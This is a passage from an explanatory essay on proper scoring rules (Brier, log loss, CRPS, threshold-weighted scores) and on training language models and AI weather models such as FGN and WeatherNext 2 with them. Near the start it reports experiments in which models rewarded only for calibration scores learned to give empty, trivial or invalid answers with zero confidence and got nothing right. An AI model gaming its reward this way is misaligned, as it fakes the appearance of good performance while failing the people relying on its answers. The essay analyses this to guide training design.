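This difference does come from boundedness. Locality isn't involved, because the confidence is about whether the answer is right, which is a yes-or-no question. Clipping confidences to between 0.001 and 0.999 would help here, because a weight of 7 would then be enough for log loss too.

But a bounded score isn't enough by itself. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for its Brier score and not for correctness, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

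They tested the log version of the combined reward in two settings. In an artificial task, the model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer nearly every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time.

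On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the collapse didn't happen. Accuracy was 59.5% with log loss, 62.1% with the Brier score and 63.0% with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration errors were 0.07, 0.03 and 0.37 respectively, so adding either score removed most of the overconfidence. Many of these questions were probably hard enough that a deliberately wrong answer would have scored better than a real attempt under log loss, but the model may never have tried this strategy, which the instructions for the artificial task had described.

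### Where non-locality does make a difference

A score is non-local in practice only when the model spreads probability over at least three outcomes. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) meets this condition in reinforcement learning by treating a model's probabilities over all possible answers to a problem as one forecast of the correct answer and scoring it with the Brier score.

Consider a problem where the model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, one popular wrong answer 60% of the time, and three other wrong answers 10% each. If each answer has its own logit, the expected pushes are:

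| Answer | Reward for correctness | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (10%) | +0.09 | +0.90 | +0.24 |
| Popular wrong answer (60%) | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| Each other wrong answer (10%) | −0.01 | −0.10 | +0.04 |

Under any local score, the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so training lowers each wrong answer's logit in proportion to its probability, as in the first two columns of pushes. The Brier score is non-local because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the wrong answers. Training on it lowers the logit of the most probable wrong answer and raises the logits of less common ones, which makes the whole distribution less concentrated.

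The Brier score barely raises the probability of a correct answer that the model almost never gives, even though the score is non-local, meaning that it also depends on the probabilities of the other answers.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of non-locality on rare outcomes. Researchers could do so by training one model with log loss and another with log loss plus the Brier score. Both objectives are unbounded, so boundedness couldn't explain a difference in how the models treat rare tokens, but the researchers would still have to adjust for the larger gradients of the combined loss.

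## What is gained when a score takes account of how far apart outcomes are?

The Brier score depends on how a forecaster spread probability over the outcomes that didn't happen, but it treats all of those outcomes as equally wrong. Suppose a hurricane peaks at Category 4 on the usual five-category scale, and three forecasters had predicted its peak:

| Forecaster | Cat. 1 | Cat. 2 | Cat. 3 | Cat. 4 | Cat. 5 | Log loss | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
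|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 1.61 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A and B both gave Category 4 a 20% chance, so log loss ties them. The Brier score ties them too, because each put 40% on two wrong categories. But A's wrong categories were next to the right one, while B expected a much weaker storm. The ranked probability score captures this by turning the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Will the storm peak at Category 2 or lower?", and adding up the squared errors:

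$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(F_k-O_k)^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories, $F_k$ is the probability the forecaster gave to category $k$ or lower, and $O_k$ is 1 if the outcome was in that range and 0 if it wasn't. For B, the sum is $0.4^2+0.8^2+0.8^2+0^2=1.44$.

The ranked probability score is strictly proper, and with five categories it can't exceed 4. It ranks C ahead of B, even though C ruled out the category that occurred. That ranking seems reasonable for a town deciding how strongly to board up its windows, but it would be a bad one for someone who had bet everything on C's forecast.

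### From categories to numbers

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same for numerical outcomes, using every possible threshold instead of a few categories. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, integrated over all thresholds. They also give an equivalent formula that needs only random draws from the forecast:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

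Here $y$ is the outcome, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. If a forecaster gives equal probability to wind speeds of 50 and 70 metres per second, and the speed turns out to be 60, the first term is 10 and the second is 5. Her CRPS is 5 metres per second, the same as for a forecaster who was certain of 65. CRPS has no upper limit because an outcome can be arbitrarily far from the forecast, but assigning zero probability to the outcome doesn't make it infinite.

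The energy score extends CRPS to several numbers at once, such as the latitude and longitude where a storm comes ashore. It replaces $|X-y|$ with the straight-line distance, optionally raised to a power between 0 and 2. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the same formula gives a proper score for any measure of distance that meets a technical condition. If all different outcomes are 1 apart, the formula gives half the Brier score.

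### Training weather models on CRPS

Weather forecasting is the main field where developers train large neural networks on a distance-aware score. Forecasters use ensembles, which are sets of simulations that start from slightly different conditions or include random variation. An ensemble doesn't give a probability for each possible state of the atmosphere, so log loss is hard to apply, but CRPS can be computed directly from the simulations.

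The first AI weather models produced a single forecast and minimised squared error. The best forecast under squared error is the average of the possible futures, so a storm that might pass to the north or to the south becomes a weak smear in between. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe an alternative from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Their network runs several times from the same starting weather, each time with different random noise. With two runs that predict $x_1$ and $x_2$, an unbiased estimate of CRPS is

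$$\tfrac12\bigl(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\bigr)$$

This score is zero if the true value lies between the two predictions. Otherwise, it is the distance from the true value to the nearer prediction. A model does not do best by spreading its predictions as widely as possible, because the noise in each run is independent and very spread-out predictions would often both land far from the true value on the same side.

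The formula has a flaw when one prediction is exactly right, because the other can then be anything without penalty. The low-precision arithmetic used in training makes exact matches more likely. Lang and colleagues corrected the flaw by mixing in 5% of a slightly biased version of CRPS.

Their model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5–20% on most upper-air measures, and it kept fine detail that the version trained on squared error blurred. It did worse in the stratosphere, which has little weight in the training loss.

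*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's FGN, which also trains on pairs of predictions. FGN combines four networks, and 32 random numbers control the variation in a forecast of 87 million values. It had a better CRPS than GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model trained by a different method, diffusion, in 99.9% of comparisons, and the average improvement was 6.5%.

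Alet and colleagues also measured how useful the forecasts would be to people deciding whether to pay for protection, as in the flood example earlier. FGN's forecasts were as useful as GenCast's for temperatures above the 99.99th percentile, and more useful for winds above that percentile. Its forecasts of cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead.

### Record heat and cyclones

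*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested WeatherNext 2, the operational version of FGN, on heat records from 2022. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

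A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble reproduces part of that advantage. It reduced the share of records the ensemble missed to 9–16%, but improved its Brier score by only 14%. The operational version of GenCast, which wasn't trained on CRPS, improved the Brier score by 21%. So the results support training models to produce a realistic range of forecasts, but they give little reason to credit CRPS in particular.

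The results also depend on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used two reconstructions of the 2022 weather, which contained about 796,000 and 623,000 records but shared only 317,000. The AI models clearly did better on the first reconstruction, but results on the second were mixed. The AI models also did better when measurements from 5,778 weather stations were used, though by a smaller margin.

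Tropical cyclones are a harder test because their strongest winds cover a small area. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN predicted the location of 2025's cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. They smoothed each ensemble into a probability map and scored the locations with log loss. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated the peak winds at short and medium range. In an earlier set of storms, FourCastNet 3, which was trained on CRPS like FGN, underestimated winds less than GenCast but had a worse CRPS around the storms. So a better average score near a storm doesn't guarantee a better forecast of its most dangerous winds.

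### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a model can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from 2022, on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample with a tropical air pressure low enough to indicate a storm of about Category 3 or above, which was roughly a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

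The control version forecast the storms fairly well, though it somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong tropical storms rarely predicted anything beyond about Category 3. When a forecast started with a storm stronger than any in its training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet it was as accurate as the others on ordinary global weather, so the usual average scores did not reveal the problem.

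Lang and colleagues list the original FourCastNet among the models trained on squared error, so this result doesn't show how a model trained on CRPS would do. Squared error may help explain why even the control version made storms too weak, but it can't explain the gap between the two versions, because both used the same loss. The missing storms caused that gap, and a model trained on CRPS would have had no examples of them either.

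Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model with strong storms removed from only one ocean basin. These did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin, presumably because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. Learning from other regions may also explain why AI models can predict local heat records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that a temperature that is unprecedented in London may be familiar from other places.

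A model trained on squared error to give a single forecast can look worse on extremes than it is. If a day has an equal chance of reaching 38 or 42 degrees, the best forecast under squared error is 40. Anyone who checks only the days that reached 42 will conclude that the model underestimates heat. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that physics-based models usually score better when researchers look only at extremes that occurred, while AI models generally score better when false alarms count more heavily than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) gave single forecasts from both kinds of model the same statistical recalibration and found that AI models were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

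### Why CRPS can neglect the far tail

Suppose a river will peak at 2 metres unless a dam fails, in which case it will reach 12 metres. The chance that the dam fails is 1 in 1,000. If $F$ gives the true probability of a value at or below each threshold and $G$ gives the forecast's, the expected extra CRPS is

$$\int\bigl(F(x)-G(x)\bigr)^2dx$$

A forecaster who ignores the dam gives cumulative probabilities that are off by 0.001 over a range of 10 metres, so her expected CRPS is only 0.00001 metres above the minimum. Another forecaster gets the dam right but predicts a normal peak of 2.01 metres, which is one centimetre too high. His error adds about 0.01 metres to his expected CRPS, roughly 1,000 times as much as hers. Even if the dam fails, the forecaster who ignored it scores 10 metres, while a forecaster with the correct probabilities scores 9.98.

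CRPS squares the error in the probability, so it has the same weakness as the Brier score for rare events. Taking account of the distance between outcomes only partly makes up for this. If the flood were ten times as high above the normal peak and ten times as rare, its average effect on the river's level would be the same, but ignoring it would add only a tenth as much to the expected CRPS.

Meteorologists respond by restricting the integral to values above a threshold. With a threshold of 5 metres, the one-centimetre error no longer affects the score, but ignoring the dam still does. This score, the threshold-weighted CRPS, remains proper as long as evaluators choose the threshold before seeing the outcome. If they instead scored forecasters only on the occasions when a dam failed, the best strategy would be to predict failure every time.

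Threshold weighting doesn't change how the score treats probabilities within the tail. A forecaster who gives the dam a 10% chance of failing has nearly 10,000 times the expected extra loss of one who gives it a 0% chance. This makes the score a poor guide for a town that could lose everything in a flood but could protect itself cheaply.

Van Velthoven and colleagues used this kind of score to evaluate forecasts of weather beyond historical records. For heat two days ahead, four AI models beat the physics-based ensemble by 18–34% when the threshold was the old record, and by 55–62% when it was two standard deviations higher, where the standard deviation is that of the local monthly maximum from year to year. Two of the four models, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast, were trained at least partly on CRPS.

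The larger advantage rests on few events, since only 28 cases in the data exceeded the higher threshold. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, while WeatherNext 2 predicted it about two-thirds as often as it occurred. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, so it scored better overall by raising fewer false alarms. That is valuable, but it isn't evidence that the model can foresee extreme heat. The results for extreme cold were more encouraging, because WeatherNext 2 also had about half the physics-based ensemble's threshold-weighted loss on the events that occurred.

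Threshold weighting makes the score no longer strictly proper, because forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same score. A model trained on it alone could predict anything for ordinary weather. Developers could add unweighted CRPS, but then they would have to decide how much accuracy on ordinary days to give up for accuracy on extreme ones. The two scores can rank models differently even when the models weren't trained on the weighted one. In forecasts two days ahead, U-Cast was 16% better than the physics-based ensemble on wind records but 19% worse on wind in general.

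### What scores can't say about tails

No threshold, however high, removes the limit that Brehmer and Strokorb proved for proper scores, which may barely penalise a forecast whose tail is far too heavy. Under CRPS, the argument takes one line. If a forecaster mixes a share $\varepsilon$ of a heavy-tailed distribution $H$ into the true distribution $F$, her expected extra loss is

$$\varepsilon^2\int\bigl(F(x)-H(x)\bigr)^2dx$$

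With a share of 1 in 1,000, the extra loss is a millionth of what it would be if she had forecast $H$ outright.

*Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* explains that a fixed threshold doesn't help because it covers a fixed part of the distribution, while the shape of the tail depends on what happens as values become more extreme. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* proves that using many scores at once doesn't help either.

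The same paper proposes checking calibration in the tail directly, with one test for occurrence and another for severity. To test occurrence, evaluators choose a high threshold and divide the share of outcomes that exceeded it by the average forecast probability of exceeding it. This ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises. To test severity, they look at where each outcome above the threshold falls in the forecast distribution of values above it. About a tenth of these outcomes should fall in the most extreme tenth of that distribution, and the same should hold for other fractions.

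A forecast can pass either check and fail the other. Someone who doubles the true probability of exceeding every high threshold gets severity right but has an occurrence ratio of one half. Conversely, suppose some days are much more dangerous than others, and a forecaster knows how many are dangerous but guesses at random which ones. Her average probabilities are right, so she passes the occurrence check. But she fails the severity check, because the largest outcomes mostly come on days she thought were safe and are far more severe than she forecast for those days.

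Wessel and colleagues applied both checks to heat records. The occurrence ratio was about 0.97 for WeatherNext 2, compared with 1.48 for the physics-based ensemble, which predicted records too rarely. WeatherNext 2 also very nearly passed the severity check. These results favor CRPS training, which other researchers had suspected makes forecasts overconfident. But the ratio is an average over many places and dates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and no finite dataset can show what happens in the limit.

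### Distances between tokens

Language models write numbers as tokens, and log loss gives no credit for a number that is close to the right one. Developers can change this by adding a term to the loss that depends on the distance between the predicted and correct numbers, but the most obvious such term has a serious flaw.

The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the least total work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. When the target is a single observed token $y$, all the probability has to move there, so the distance is

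$$\sum_v q_v\,d(v,y)$$

where $d(v,y)$ is the distance between tokens $v$ and $y$. This is the first term of CRPS without the second, and it isn't proper. Suppose the next digit is 1 with a probability of 99.9% and 9 with a probability of 0.1%. The earth mover's distance is lowest on average when the model gives 9 no chance at all. Adding log loss with equal weight prevents a zero, but the best forecast for 9 is still only about 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The distortion grows with distance, so the loss suppresses exactly the rare, extreme values that someone worried about disasters would want the model to keep.

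Restoring the second term of CRPS removes this distortion. For digits, the result is the ranked probability score. Adding it to log loss gives a strictly proper score that has an unbounded penalty and gives credit for near misses. Adding the squared difference between the model's average digit and the actual one instead doesn't distort the best forecast either, but it is a weak signal, because a model that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 8 gets a perfect score on that term when the answer is 4.

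Comparing digits is an imperfect way to measure how close two numbers are. The numbers 1,999 and 2,000 differ in every digit, while 1,000 and 9,000 differ in only one. To avoid this, developers could sample several complete answers from the model, convert them to numbers and calculate CRPS from those. They would still need to choose a scale. The gap between 10 and 1,000 deaths is smaller than the gap between 100,000 and 102,000 if they count deaths, but much larger if they compare ratios. For flight numbers and postcodes, numerical distance means almost nothing.

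Most text doesn't contain numbers, and there is no agreed distance between sentences. "The dam is safe" differs from "The dam is unsafe" by only two letters, but has almost no words in common with "There is no danger of a breach." Developers could measure distance with the embeddings that a network learns for its tokens, but these tend to be similar for words that appear in similar contexts, as "safe" and "unsafe" often do. A loss based on them could give only a small penalty to a reassuring answer when the correct answer is a warning.

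Under a strictly proper score, a badly chosen distance doesn't change which forecast is best, but it does change which mistakes cost the most.
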